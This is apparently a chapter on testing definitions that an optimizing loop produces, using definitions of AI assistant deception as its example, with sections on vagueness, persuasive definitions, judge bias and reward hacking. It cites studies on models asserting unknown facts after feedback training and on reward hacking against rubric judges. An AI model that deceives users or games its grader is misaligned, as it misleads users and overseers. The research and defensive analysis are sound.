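Counting the words in its definition, a one-word term for a 30-word condition saves words by its second use, while a three-word term for a four-word phrase saves none until its eighth. The savings grow quickly when terms build on one another. If the first of ten terms uses a basic term twice in its definition, and each later term uses the previous one twice, writing out the tenth in full takes 1,024 copies of the basic term.

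Word counts don't measure the effort of learning a term or what people can do with it once they know it. A term with enough supporting lemmas, like the one good definition in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, lets people reason without keeping every detail in mind, and they may find proofs they would never have found with its definition written out each time.

### The elimination test

To test a new term, researchers replace it with its definition everywhere and check whether they lose any result, distinction or brevity. If a proof becomes too long to follow, the term was useful. If a claim in the old vocabulary no longer follows, the definition was creative, meaning that it added a hidden assumption, and the researchers should state that assumption openly and look for evidence for it. If the replacement changes which cases count, the phrase they substituted is not equivalent to the term.

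Replacing A, D and U in the inflated definition of deception gives:

> An answer is deceptive if and only if it presents a claim as true while the assistant's latest notes or actions rely on the opposite, in a setting where the user is likely to believe the claim.

"Assertoric-doxastic divergence under credal uptake" can be deleted, because it only labelled the condition that followed it. The definition shrinks from more than 80 words to 35 and still classifies every answer the same way. A structural score that counted linked concepts would have risen with each coined term, so researchers who use such a score should calculate it after replacing those terms.

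Some technical terms are worth keeping under this test. The starting definition contained one, "treats as false", which stands for about a dozen words about what the assistant's notes and actions rely on. If the researchers write a manual with twenty rules that use the term, they should keep it, because replacing it each time would add about 165 words and make the rules harder to compare.

New notation can also allow new inferences. Suppose the researchers add a rule that D(*L*) includes everything that follows logically from the claims in it. If the notes record that exactly 38 of 40 tests passed and the assistant reports that at least 39 did, a program can now derive the conflict and flag the answer. But the rule would also flag an assistant that had noted two facts and honestly failed to see what followed from them. Because the rule changes which answers are flagged, the researchers should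 try it on new test sessions, as they would any other clause.

Sometimes no plain phrase can replace the new term. Suppose the generator's definition requires "sufficient credal uptake", written U(*a*, *p*) > θ, but gives no way to measure U and no value for θ. Each researcher who applies the definition will then have to decide what counts as sufficient.

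## Vague wording that is read differently at each test

Judges can read a word like "sufficient" differently at each test, and this can raise a definition's score. Suppose the loop scores each definition of deception on three tests and arrives at this:

> An answer by an AI assistant is deceptive if and only if it does not reflect what the assistant knows.

"Reflect" has at least two readings here. On the contradiction reading, an answer is deceptive if it states the opposite of something in the assistant's notes. On the omission reading, it is also deceptive if it leaves out anything in the notes that bears on the user's question. The omission reading catches half-truths, such as a fund report that mentions good years but not losses. It also counts many honest summaries as deceptive, because summaries leave things out. Here are invented scores for both readings.

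| Test | Contradiction reading | Omission reading | Better reading at each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged deceptions caught (%) | 60 | 95 | 95 |
| Honest answers correctly excluded (%) | 95 | 45 | 95 |
| Judge's rating of its promise for research (out of 100) | 55 | 80 | 80 |
| Average | 70 | 73 | 90 |

A judge who reinterprets the definition at each test may choose whichever reading makes most sense there. "Reflect" seems to mean giving the whole picture when somebody asks about half-truths, but only not contradicting the notes when somebody objects that honest summaries leave things out. The vague definition then averages 90, far more than either of its precise versions.

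Nobody could get these results by using the definition. With equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers, a researcher would sort 78% correctly on the contradiction reading and 70% on the omission reading. To reach 95%, they would have to apply the omission reading to the deceptive answers and the contradiction reading to the honest ones, so they would already need to know which answers were deceptive.

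Exploited vagueness is wording that scores well on fruitfulness when read in a strong sense and avoids counterexamples when read in a weak sense, although no single reading does both.

### Vagueness, ambiguity, generality and open texture

"Vague" in everyday speech covers several properties of words, and not all of them let a reading shift.

A term is vague in the strict sense if it has borderline cases. A user who asks when a train leaves is likely to believe the answer, and one who asks for a short story isn't. It is less clear whether someone who asks for a horoscope is likely to believe it.

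A term is ambiguous if it has several meanings. A "wrong" answer may be incorrect or immoral, and making each meaning exact would not remove the ambiguity. In the definition above, "reflect" is ambiguous, and the omission reading is also vague because there are borderline cases of what bears on a question.

A general term applies to many different things, but it can have the same meaning each time, as "claim" can when it covers dates, prices and test results. Generality alone therefore doesn't allow a definition to be read differently at each test. A definition can also have one clear meaning and still be empty, like the one that counted every effect on a belief as deception.

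The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945 for the possibility that an unforeseen case will leave people unsure whether a word applies, even if it was always clear before. He imagined a creature that seems to be an ordinary cat until it grows gigantic. Waismann thought that more accurate rules could fix vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can foresee every case. For example, "the assistant" seems clear until developers run two copies that share a log, and one copy answers a user without seeing the other's notes.

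### Why selection favors shifting readings

Let *s*(*r*, *t*) be the score of reading *r* on test *t*. Then

average over *t* of [max over *r* of *s*(*r*, *t*)] ≥ max over *r* of [average over *t* of *s*(*r*, *t*)].

The left side is a definition's score when judges choose the best reading at each test, and the right side is the score of its best single reading. The two are equal only if one reading is at least as good as all the others on every test.

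The gap can be large. Suppose that the scores of precise readings vary independently from test to test, with a normal distribution, an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. A vague definition with ten such readings will average about 85 if judges choose the highest-scoring reading on each test. The best single reading of the ten will average about 79 over three tests, but only about 73 over thirty. Adding tests increases the vague definition's advantage because a precise reading's high and low scores average out, while judges can still choose a new reading of the vague definition for each test.

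Suppose a search produces 990 precise definitions and ten vague ones of this kind, and scores them all on thirty tests. The best precise definition will average about 76, so the vague ones will almost certainly take the top ten places, even though none of their readings is better, on average, than a typical precise definition.

This is extremal Goodhart. When a definition has only one reading, a high average score means that the same concept did well across the tests. Among the top scorers in a large search, a high average may only mean that judges could read the wording in many ways. Selection alone produces this effect, without any intent to mislead. Training the generator on the scores can also produce adversarial Goodhart, as it can with jargon. New judges would expose a definition that won by luck, but they won't expose this problem if they shift between readings in the same way.

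### Motte-and-bailey doctrines

In arguments, people sometimes shift between readings themselves. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, calls a position that depends on this a motte-and-bailey doctrine, after a type of medieval castle. The bailey was desirable land that was hard to defend. The motte was a mound with a stone tower, which was unpleasant to live in but easy to defend. The owners retreated to the motte when attacked and returned to the bailey afterward. Similarly, someone can make an exciting claim, defend only a dull one when challenged, and return to the exciting claim once the critics have gone.

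Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) gives the example "reality is socially constructed". This is uncontroversial if it means that people experience the world through their society's categories, so that the same bluish-green might look blue to someone from one culture and green to someone from another. It is exciting, but much harder to defend, if it means that people construct the world itself and could have constructed it differently.

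A redefinition can produce the same effect. Shackel gives the example of the sociologist David Bloor, who defined knowledge as whatever people take to be knowledge. Bloor's claims then seem to be about knowledge in the ordinary sense, but he can defend them as claims about beliefs that a group endorses. Shackel points out that, strictly, each use of the word should have a subscript showing its sense.

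Shackel also tests Michel Foucault's statement that truth is "a system of ordered procedures" for producing and circulating statements. When he substitutes this phrase for "truth" in one of Foucault's passages, the surprising claims become mundane remarks about institutions. In another passage he marks 14 references to truth. By his count, eight fit only the redefined sense, three fit only the ordinary sense, and three fit both.

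Shackel's paper is openly polemical, and a more sympathetic reader might interpret these passages differently. He says that diagnosing a doctrine as a motte and bailey is "invariably fatal" to it. That seems too strong for definitions, since the contradiction reading of "reflect" may be worth keeping on its own merits. Narrowing a definition in response to an objection is also legitimate, as long as one no longer credits it with results that depended on the wider reading.

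In an optimizing loop, different judges can read the same wording differently, so its meaning may shift without anyone arguing dishonestly. Shackel remarks on the blog Practical Ethics that it is difficult to convict people of intellectual wrongs, but researchers can check for shifting readings without proving that anyone committed one.

### Statements that only sound profound

A definition can benefit from vagueness even if it has no good reading, because readers tend to assume it has one. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) studied this with sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which websites generated by combining buzzwords at random. Participants rated how profound each sentence was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). Some studies also included vague tweets by the author Deepak Chopra, motivational quotations,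 or mundane statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention".

| Study | Participants analysed | Random sentences | Chopra's tweets | Motivational quotations | Mundane statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 | 2.6 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 187 | 2.46 | 2.77 | – | – |
| 3 | 114 | 2.72 (with tweets) | 2.72 (with random sentences) | 3.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 232 | 2.29 | – | 3.13 | – |

On average, participants found the random sentences somewhat profound, and in the first study 27% of participants gave them an average rating above 3. Participants still rated the motivational quotations higher, so they could partly tell the difference. They were also right to rate the mundane statements low, since those are true but not deep. But a loop that rewarded an impression of depth would rank meaningless sentences above mundane true ones.

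In all four studies, people who did better on a test of common reasoning errors gave the random sentences lower ratings, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.34. *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* (Dolan, 2025) reports that a later meta-analysis also linked higher ratings to lower cognitive ability and greater faith in intuition.

Pennycook and colleagues suggest that some people mistake vagueness for profundity, and that participants may assume that statements in a psychology study are supposed to mean something. They compare this with a 1949 demonstration by Forer, who gave all his students the same character sketch, taken from an astrology book, and told each of them it was personal. Every student accepted at least 8 of the 13 statements. Each student could read the same words as a description of themselves, much as judges can read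 the same definition to suit different tests.

### How language models rate such statements

Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, had several models rate how profound Pennycook's random sentences were. GPT-4's average rating was 3.70, while people's was 2.56. Prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step didn't help, but showing it one or three examples lowered its ratings to about the human level. A version of Llama 2 trained on human feedback rated the sentences as more profound than a version without this training.

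Newer models can have a similar weakness. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes how Christoph Heilig asked OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate increasingly far-fetched variations on a plain text about a man walking in the rain. The models consistently gave nonsense higher marks for literary quality, even when they used their reasoning features. This work has not yet passed peer review. Strange prose might also deserve some credit for style, but adding nonsense to an argument sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the models' evaluation of it, which is more worrying for definitions.

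Heilig also noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his published test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggests that OpenAI may have adjusted the model to recognize them. Researchers testing a judge should therefore write new nonsense phrases.

Models also differ a lot in how often they challenge nonsensical prompts. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that, on a benchmark measuring this, models before late 2025 accepted such prompts at least half the time, but newer Claude models then began to challenge more than 70% of them. Rating a definition is a different task, however, so a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

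A student project described in AMSI's *Can AI be profound* suggests one possible cause. It examined how Llama 3 internally represents 600 profound, pseudo-profound and mundane statements. A classifier told the three kinds apart from these representations with 98% accuracy, but the representations mainly reflected how abstract the words were, so profound and pseudo-profound statements lay close together.

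Training can also make a generator's wording vaguer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) found that training models on human feedback increased their use of "weasel words", such as "may help in some cases", and other forms of speech that disregard the truth. But the training also made models more likely to state outright that a product had a feature the user wanted when they didn't know whether it did. They did so in 84.5% of such cases after the training, compared with 20.9% before.

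Telling judges to penalize vague wording may not work well. In Liang and colleagues' human studies, people barely agreed on which responses had these faults, with agreement between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI judge matched the majority's verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, but that verdict means less when people disagree so much.

### When inexact concepts are useful

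Some inexact definitions are worth keeping, because a new concept may usefully direct attention to something that researchers don't yet understand well enough to define precisely. Biologists, for example, used the concept of a gene productively for decades before they knew what genes were made of.

Justus argues that precision usually makes a concept more fruitful, because it is hard to derive testable predictions from vague statements. But he describes two kinds of exception. Scientists may not yet have recognized the laws that a more precise concept would let them state, in which case the precision brings no benefit for now. Or what the concept describes may be imprecise, as Carnap thought might be true of some psychological concepts. For instance, a rough ranking may represent a person's degree of belief better than an exact probability does.

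The definition of deception has a similar limit. Researchers could replace "likely to believe" with "believes with a probability above 0.7", but a log doesn't contain this probability, so they would have to guess it. They might then agree with each other less often than they did with the original wording.

In a reply to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, Carnap required only that the explicatum be more precise than the explicandum, not that it be completely precise. He also recommended clarifying the explicandum informally before replacing it. If it is ambiguous, it may need several explicata. Justus adds that if it is too vague, nobody can judge whether a proposed explicatum is similar to it.

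### The fixed-reading test

Researchers can tolerate some inexactness and still prevent judges from exploiting it:

1. Before scoring a definition, write down one reading of it, with examples of cases that it covers and excludes.
2. Use this reading for every test.
3. If the reading doesn't settle a case, mark the case as undecided.

If a definition has two plausible readings, the researchers should score each as a separate candidate, much as Shackel uses subscripts to separate two senses of a word. In the invented example, the contradiction reading then scores 70 and the omission reading 73. Suppose the sound definition of deception averages 78 on the same tests, with scores of 80, 92 and 62. That is lower than the vague definition's 90 but higher than either precise reading's score.

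Writing down how to read the definition may not be enough, because people can drift from that reading without noticing. The researchers should mix the deceptive and honest answers together and hide which are which from whoever applies the definition, so that person can't choose a reading to suit the test. Having two people sort the same answers independently also helps. If they often disagree, the written reading is probably still too vague.

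The researchers should report undecided cases separately, not drop them. Here are invented results for 200 answers.

| Definition | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Right among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound definition | 160 | 20 | 20 | 89% |
| Vague definition with a fixed reading | 58 | 2 | 140 | 97% |

The vague definition looks better if one counts only the decided cases, but it leaves 140 answers that someone must sort by other means. This may be acceptable for a new concept researchers are still developing, especially if the number of undecided cases falls as they learn more, but it is a poor result for a definition they need to use now.

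Researchers can still change a reading after fixing it. If two copies of an assistant turn out to share a log, the researchers can mark those answers as undecided and then extend the definition to cover them. But they must then rerun every test with the extended reading, since the old scores measured a different definition.

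## Persuasive definitions

Fixing the reading of a definition settles which cases it covers, but the word it defines can still influence the judge. Most people care about deception, so a finding about "deception" sounds important whatever the word stands for. Suppose the loop has a judge rate how much each definition would help research, and it arrives at this:

> In the full sense of the word, an AI assistant's answer is deceptive if and only if it expresses more certainty than the assistant's notes do.

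A program could easily apply this definition by looking for words such as "probably" and "may". The definition could also support an impressive result, such as a 90% fall in the assistant's rate of deception after researchers train it to say "probably" more often. But under this definition, an assistant isn't deceptive if it notes that two tests failed and then tells the user that all the tests passed, because its note and its answer are equally certain. It is deceptive if it notes that a train probably leaves at 9:05 and then tells the user that the train leaves at 9:05. So the result is about overconfidence, which may be worth reducing, but measuring it doesn't let researchers identify which false answers were deceptive.

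### Stevenson's account

*Is Every Definition Persuasive?* (Pruś and Aberdein, 2022) traces the term "persuasive definition" to a 1938 essay by the philosopher Charles Stevenson, who developed the idea in a 1944 book. Stevenson distinguished a word's descriptive meaning (roughly, what it applies to) from its emotive meaning (the attitude it tends to express and arouse). A persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning and keeps the emotive meaning, while a quasi-definition does the reverse.

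His main example is a conversation about culture. One speaker says that a man lacks culture because he has little formal education, talks roughly and makes only obvious references to history and literature. The other accepts most of this but replies that "in the true and full sense of the term" culture means imaginative sensitivity and originality, which the man has. The two speakers needn't disagree about what the man is like. By redefining the word, the second speaker extends to him the admiration that people used to reserve for the well educated.

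As an example of a quasi-definition, Stevenson quotes a fictional character who says that blackguards are the most sincere and interesting people imaginable and that honest men are boring. The character uses "blackguard" for the same people everyone else does, but wants his listener to admire them.

### An argument from classification and an argument from values

In *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions*, Macagno and Walton (2008) reconstruct such definitions as two linked arguments. The conclusion of the argument from classification becomes a premise of the argument from values.

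| Step | General form | The example of culture |
|---|---|---|
| Individual premise | *a* has property F | The man is imaginative and original |
| Classification premise | Anything with property F can be classified as G | Anyone imaginative and original is a person of culture |
| Conclusion | *a* is G | The man is a person of culture |
| Value premise | The listener judges a certain value to be positive | The listener thinks culture is a good thing |
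| Commitment premise | If the value is good, it supports commitment to a goal | If culture is good, that supports honouring people who have it |
| Conclusion | The value is a reason to keep that commitment | The listener has a reason to honour the man |

A persuasive definition replaces an argument's classification premise and leaves its value premise alone, whereas a quasi-definition attacks the value premise. The argument also has a negative version, in which a bad value is a reason to give up a commitment. The word "deceptive" is normally used this way.

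Stevenson had a behaviourist theory of meaning, on which a word's emotive meaning is its tendency to produce certain reactions. Macagno and Walton object that the same word can affect people differently, so its meaning would vary from listener to listener. They also think the theory doesn't explain how a word can support a conclusion. On their account, a word persuades because people use it as the starting point of an argument that relies on commonly accepted beliefs and that the listener may not notice. Oya, introducing his Spanish translation of Stevenson's essay, points out that Stevenson's analysis requires only that a word's evaluative charge can survive a change in its factual meaning, so it doesn't need his theory of meaning.

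For checking definitions, the reconstruction is more useful because it shows where to look for problems. Macagno and Walton attach critical questions to the argument from classification, including whether the classification premise rests merely on a doubtful assumption about how people use a word. The certainty definition fails on this question. The judge accepts that reducing deception is valuable, but formed that belief about lies and cover-ups, not about leaving out "probably".

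### When persuasion is legitimate

The philosopher Richard Robinson called persuasive definition "at best a mistake and at worst a lie", because it changes people's values while seeming to correct their knowledge. Stevenson did not condemn it in general, and Walton defended it as a form of argument that can be reasonable. Pruś and Aberdein follow Walton. They call a definition persuasive if someone uses it to support a claim in a discussion and an alternative definition exists. They suggest treating it as an argument, in which the person who offers the definition has the burden of proof and must give a sufficient reason for replacing the existing meaning. Whether to allow persuasion depends on the type of discussion.

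Many good explications are persuasive by this standard, because Carnap's method often keeps a familiar word and changes what it covers, and people offer explications to support claims. Persuasiveness is a failure only when a definition's score rises because the judge credits its results with the value people attach to the word, although those results concern something narrower or different that lacks that value.

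*Persuasive Definitions* (Macagno and Walton, 2008) quotes an example from research. A critic said that a 1968 book by the political scientist Samuel Huntington classified South Africa, then under apartheid, as a "satisfied society". Huntington later explained that he meant a society whose people were for some reason not protesting about their lot, whether it was good or awful. A finding about societies without protest may be useful, but a reader who sees the word "satisfied" will think it is about contentment.

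### How a score rewards the change

The word's prestige may not cancel out when a judge compares definitions, even though every candidate in the loop defines the same word. It would cancel out if the judge added the same bonus to each rating. But a judge may instead multiply the strength of a definition's results by the importance of their subject, and infer that importance from the word.

Suppose deception has an importance of 9 out of 10 and overconfidence 3. The starting definition supports results with a strength of 5, because deception is hard to study. The certainty definition supports results with a strength of 8, because a program can count hedges. Multiplying importance by strength gives the starting definition a score of 45. The certainty definition scores 72 if the judge uses the importance of deception, the word being defined, but only 24 if the judge uses the importance of overconfidence,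 which is what the definition describes. If judges go by the word, optimizing the score therefore favors definitions that describe whatever is easiest to get results about. "Safety" could come to mean refusing certain requests, and "agency" the number of steps a system takes without asking for help.

Selection can lead to such wording even if the generator has no bias towards it. Suppose ten of a thousand candidates drift to an easier subject by chance. The judge's ratings average 68 for the ordinary candidates and 84 for these ten, with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. The drifting definitions will then take about seven of the top ten places and almost certainly the first. This is extremal Goodhart, because the word is a good guide to the subject among ordinary candidates, nearly all of which describe some kind of deception, but not among the top scorers.

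If the loop trains the generator on the ratings, the generator may learn to keep the valued word while changing what it refers to, which makes the failure adversarial. Rewriting a definition to use a valued word can also be causal Goodhart, since calling a subject "safety" does not make it more important.

Researchers can tell whether selection or training causes the drift by sampling unselected definitions from the generator before and after training. If about 1% of them drift both times, selection is responsible, and a better judge may be enough to fix it. If the share rises from 1% to 40%, training has taught the generator to produce drifting definitions. After a change of judge, the generator will still produce many bad candidates, and it may go on to exploit other words the new judge values.

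### Pinder's case for counting uptake

A definition might be a success because it wins people over. Pinder (2017), in *Does Experimental Philosophy Have a Role to Play in Carnapian Explication?*, argues that a concept can be fruitful partly because the relevant community takes it up. He borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Evolutionary biologists measure fitness by counting offspring, and have mostly ignored philosophers' more elaborate accounts of it. If the philosophers meant their accounts for biologists, it is natural to say that the accounts weren't very fruitful.

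Like Brun, Pinder thinks fruitfulness has several criteria and that the purpose determines which of them matter. He thinks the purpose also determines which community's uptake counts. He doubts that uptake is ever enough by itself, but thinks it may sometimes be necessary. He leaves open whether a concept must actually be adopted or only be likely to be adopted.

His argument is that a fruitful concept helps an inquiry make progress, and that getting everyone to use the same concepts can itself be progress. He gives three reasons for this:

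- Theorists sometimes design a concept specifically for a community to adopt, and we should take their intentions seriously.
- The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that a mature science has a consensus on what good work looks like, and such a consensus plausibly requires shared concepts.
- Shared concepts make it easier to communicate and collaborate, and they make collective knowledge possible. Astronomers as a group could not know whether Pluto was a planet while they had no common idea of what a planet was.

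### Koch's reply

In *Carnapian Explications, Experimental Philosophy, and Fruitful Concepts*, Koch replies that this conflates two ways in which a new concept can succeed. Fruitfulness is a matter of theoretical success, which means that people would make progress by using the concept, whereas practical success means that they do use it. A concept may spread for reasons other than fruitfulness, such as its catchiness, people's prejudices or its supporters' power. In a racist community, a racist concept may spread more easily than its rivals, and by Pinder's criterion it would then be more fruitful, other things being equal. Koch thinks that when things go well, people adopt a concept because it is fruitful, not the other way round.

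He answers each of Pinder's reasons. Theorists who want others to adopt their concepts want practical success as well as theoretical success, so their intentions don't show that the two are the same. Even if mature science is valuable and requires shared concepts, the sharing need not have the same kind of value. For example, sound moral judgement sometimes requires hard thinking, but hard thinking isn't morally good in itself, since planning a murder requires it too. And shared knowledge is worth having only if it is interesting. If the astronomers had all adopted a vague and obscure concept of a planet, they would have gained nothing by using it to share what they knew.

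Koch does allow that when a scientific community works well, its willingness to adopt a concept is some evidence that the concept is fruitful. But developers might adopt the certainty definition because it gives them a figure for deception that is easy to lower. If the loop then trained the generator to write whatever definitions developers adopt, their adoption would become weaker evidence of fruitfulness.

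### The case of "planet"

We can try out both views on the 2006 redefinition of "planet". The International Astronomical Union first considered a draft that did not require a planet to have cleared its neighbourhood. This draft would have kept Pluto as a planet and added Eris, a similar body whose discovery had helped start the debate.

The condition about clearing the neighbourhood marks a large physical difference. By a 2006 calculation, each of the eight planets has over 5,000 times the mass of everything else in its neighbourhood. The ratio is 0.07 for Pluto, 0.1 for Eris and 0.33 for the largest asteroid. The difference arose because the planets swept up or scattered the material around them and the smaller bodies didn't. This supports Koch, because the difference would exist even if no astronomer had accepted the definition. If astronomers had all accepted the draft definition instead,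 uptake would have been just as high, but the word "planet" would not have marked this difference.

However, the union also wanted astronomers to use the word in the same way. Given this aim, Pinder finds it plausible that uptake was necessary for the definition to be fruitful. If half the astronomers had ignored the vote, the definition would have failed to give them a common vocabulary, however well it matched the physics. Koch can agree and call this a practical failure. It seems more useful for a loop to score the two kinds of success separately, because a combined score could rise through popularity alone. But a loop meant to standardize a vocabulary should still measure uptake.

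Pruś and Aberdein count the International Astronomical Union's definition of "planet" as persuasive in their sense. They note that it remains controversial, and that Jim Bridenstine, a former head of NASA, believes Pluto is a planet. But the union stated its conditions openly, and people can assess the physical difference it describes without caring about the word "planet". The case for the certainty definition, by contrast, fails without the word "deceptive".

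### Haslanger's ameliorative analysis

Some definitions are openly meant to change what a valued word means. In a 2000 paper, the philosopher Sally Haslanger asked what we want our concepts of gender and race to be, not only what people mean by them now. This approach, called ameliorative analysis, aims to improve a concept. She proposed, roughly, that women are people whom society subordinates because it takes them to have female bodily features. The definition is meant to help explain and fight injustice.

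Pinder counts Haslanger's project as explication if fruitfulness can include political and social ends. He stresses two problems that Haslanger raised. It is unclear whether all females have anything social in common, and any definition of "woman" may carry values that marginalize some of them. Her own definition has a problem of this kind, because a woman whom nobody subordinated would not count as a woman.

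Koch uses the same case against Pinder's suggestion that we estimate uptake by asking a community whether the new concept captures the central features of the old one. Feminists would presumably say that "female human being" is closer to the ordinary concept of a woman than Haslanger's definition. But they might still adopt hers, because they may want a concept that departs from the ordinary one.

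Haslanger's proposal is a hard case because, like a persuasive definition, it keeps a word with strong associations and changes what it describes. Under a new label, her concept would support the same claims about subordination but do less to change how people think about women. Her proposal differs from the certainty definition because she says what she is changing and why. A reader can reject her aim, or accept it and argue that another definition would serve it better. Her openness doesn't make the definition right, but it helps the judge avoid mistaking a new classification for a discovery about the old one.

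### The neutral-label test

The neutral-label test measures how much of a score comes from the word:

1. Replace the valued word with an arbitrary label, such as "K", in the definition and in every result that supports it.
2. Do the same for the starting definition and the other candidates. Delete phrases such as "in the full sense of the word", which add praise but no condition.
3. Have a judge who hasn't seen the originals score the new versions.

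Here are invented results for the two definitions of deception.

| Definition | Rating with "deceptive" | Rating with "K" | Answers sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting definition | 68 | 61 | 88% |
| Certainty definition | 84 | 42 | 52% |

An arbitrary label makes any text more awkward, so a small drop in score means little. Here the certainty definition loses 42 points and the starting definition only 7, which reverses their ranking. Every candidate definition should get the same label, because Giffin and colleagues found with "Depathapy" that even an invented name can make an explanation more satisfying.

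A judge may guess which word the label replaced. This does no harm if the guess comes from the definition's conditions. Researchers can even use such guesses by asking other judges which everyday word fits each definition. If they answer "deception" for the starting definition and "overconfidence" for the optimized one, the optimized version defines a different concept.

The test resembles the philosopher David Chalmers's method for exposing verbal disputes, or disputes about words. The parties stop using the disputed term and look for a remaining disagreement that, if settled, would at least partly settle the original dispute. The dispute was about more than the word if they find one, and was probably verbal if they don't. The method is a rule of thumb and can fail when the remaining vocabulary is too limited.

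Suppose one researcher says that training reduced the assistant's deception by 90%, and another says that training didn't reduce it at all. If they describe the results without the word "deception", both may agree that overconfident answers fell by 90% and that answers contradicting the notes stayed as common as before. In that case, they disagreed only about what to call deception. If they still disagree about whether overconfident answers harm users as much as contradictions do, that question is worth studying.

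A person can also keep an objection by restating it without the redefined word. Macagno and Walton discuss a dialogue in which Mary cuts into a lunch queue and John calls her selfish. She defines "selfish" as acting on one's own desires, points out that everybody always does this, and concludes that he can't blame her for it. John can accept her definition and still say that cutting in was unfair to the people who were ahead of her.

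Chalmers's method tests a disagreement between people, while the neutral-label test checks one judge's rating and works even when nobody disagrees. Both can mislead when the word itself matters. *Verbal Disputes* acknowledges that what ought to count as falling under a term can be a serious practical question. If a law bans deceptive products, for instance, what counts as "deceptive" determines who has broken it. A judge who sees only the neutral label "K" can't tell whether a definition would suit that law. The test would also remove part of the purpose of Haslanger's definition.

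In such cases, researchers should still run the test, but they shouldn't reject a definition merely because its rating falls. They can also check whether the word's value judgment carries over to the cases it now covers, by showing users some of the answers with the assistant's notes, without calling any answer deceptive, and asking how strongly they object. If users object to a false test report but hardly mind an unhedged train time, results about the train time should go under another name. This check can't settle an ameliorative proposal, because its author may want to change what people object to and would then have to argue for that change directly.

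## Definitions written to a judge's taste

A neutral label hides a valued word from the judge, but the definition's length, style and school of thought remain in view. Suppose the judge is fond of theories that explain language in terms of the commitments speakers make, and the loop arrives at this:

> An AI assistant's answer is deceptive if and only if it makes a commitment to the user that the assistant's notes or actions do not match. A commitment is factual if it is about how things are, and practical if it is about what the assistant will do.

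The definition is clear and draws a neat distinction. It correctly covers an assistant that reports passing tests while its notes list two failures. But it also covers an assistant that honestly says it will check an appendix and then runs out of time. The second assistant needs to plan better, so the definition groups two problems with different remedies.

A definition is written to a judge's taste if it gets its score from features that one judge happens to like, and no research purpose explains why those features would help. Such features could include needless jargon, plain prose, a certain length or a favourite distinction. The research purpose matters because the commitment definition, for example, could be good for a study of whether assistants keep their word.

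### How training raises the bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Averaging many ratings of the same definition removes most of the noise but not the judge's bias, which recurs whenever a definition has a certain feature. If the bias favours some definitions over others, the generator can raise its score by writing more of the favoured kind.

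Suppose a definition starts with a quality of 60 and no bias, and in each round the generator makes whichever change raises the score most. The first real improvement adds 8 points of quality, the next 4, then 2, then 1, because the obvious faults are the easiest to find. A change that suits the judge's taste adds 2.5 points of bias but lowers quality by 1 point, perhaps by making a condition vaguer, so it raises the score by 1.5. The generator makes real improvements for the first three rounds. In the fourth, the next improvement would add only 1 point, so the generator makes a change that suits the judge's taste instead, and it does the same in every later round.

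| Round | Quality | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 74 | 0 | 74 |
| 10 | 67 | 17.5 | 84.5 |
| 17 | 60 | 35 | 95 |

By round 17 the definition is no better than it was at the start, though its score has risen in every round. If changes made to suit the judge's taste didn't lower quality, the generator would start making them one round earlier, and quality would stall at 72 instead of falling. Real training mixes both kinds of change, but it also shifts toward changes that suit the judge's taste as improvements in quality become scarcer. Wang and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when the expected bias rises while the expected quality stays flat or falls.

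### Overoptimizing reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, before rubrics became a common source of training scores. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters to supply the "true" scores. They trained smaller reward models to predict the large model's preferences, then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models, either by picking the best of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. As optimization increased, the true score rose at first and later fell.

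For picking the best of *n*, the change in the true score followed the formula

*d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the reward model, and *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The divergence for the best of *n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. So if the peak came at the best of 10, picking the best of about 740 would undo the whole gain. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more comparisons, held up better.

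Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline in the true score mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes answers outside the range the reward model learned from. Ordinary noise alone would have slowed the score's rise without reversing it.

### Training on rubrics in 2026

Three studies from 2026 examine the newer method, in which a general-purpose language model grades each answer against a rubric and another model is trained on the grades. None of them trained a model to write definitions, but the method would be well suited to optimizing definitions in a loop.

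| Study | Model trained | Judge in training | Estimate of true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5, mainly 7 billion | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3.5-27B with a planted bias | The same judge without the planted bias |

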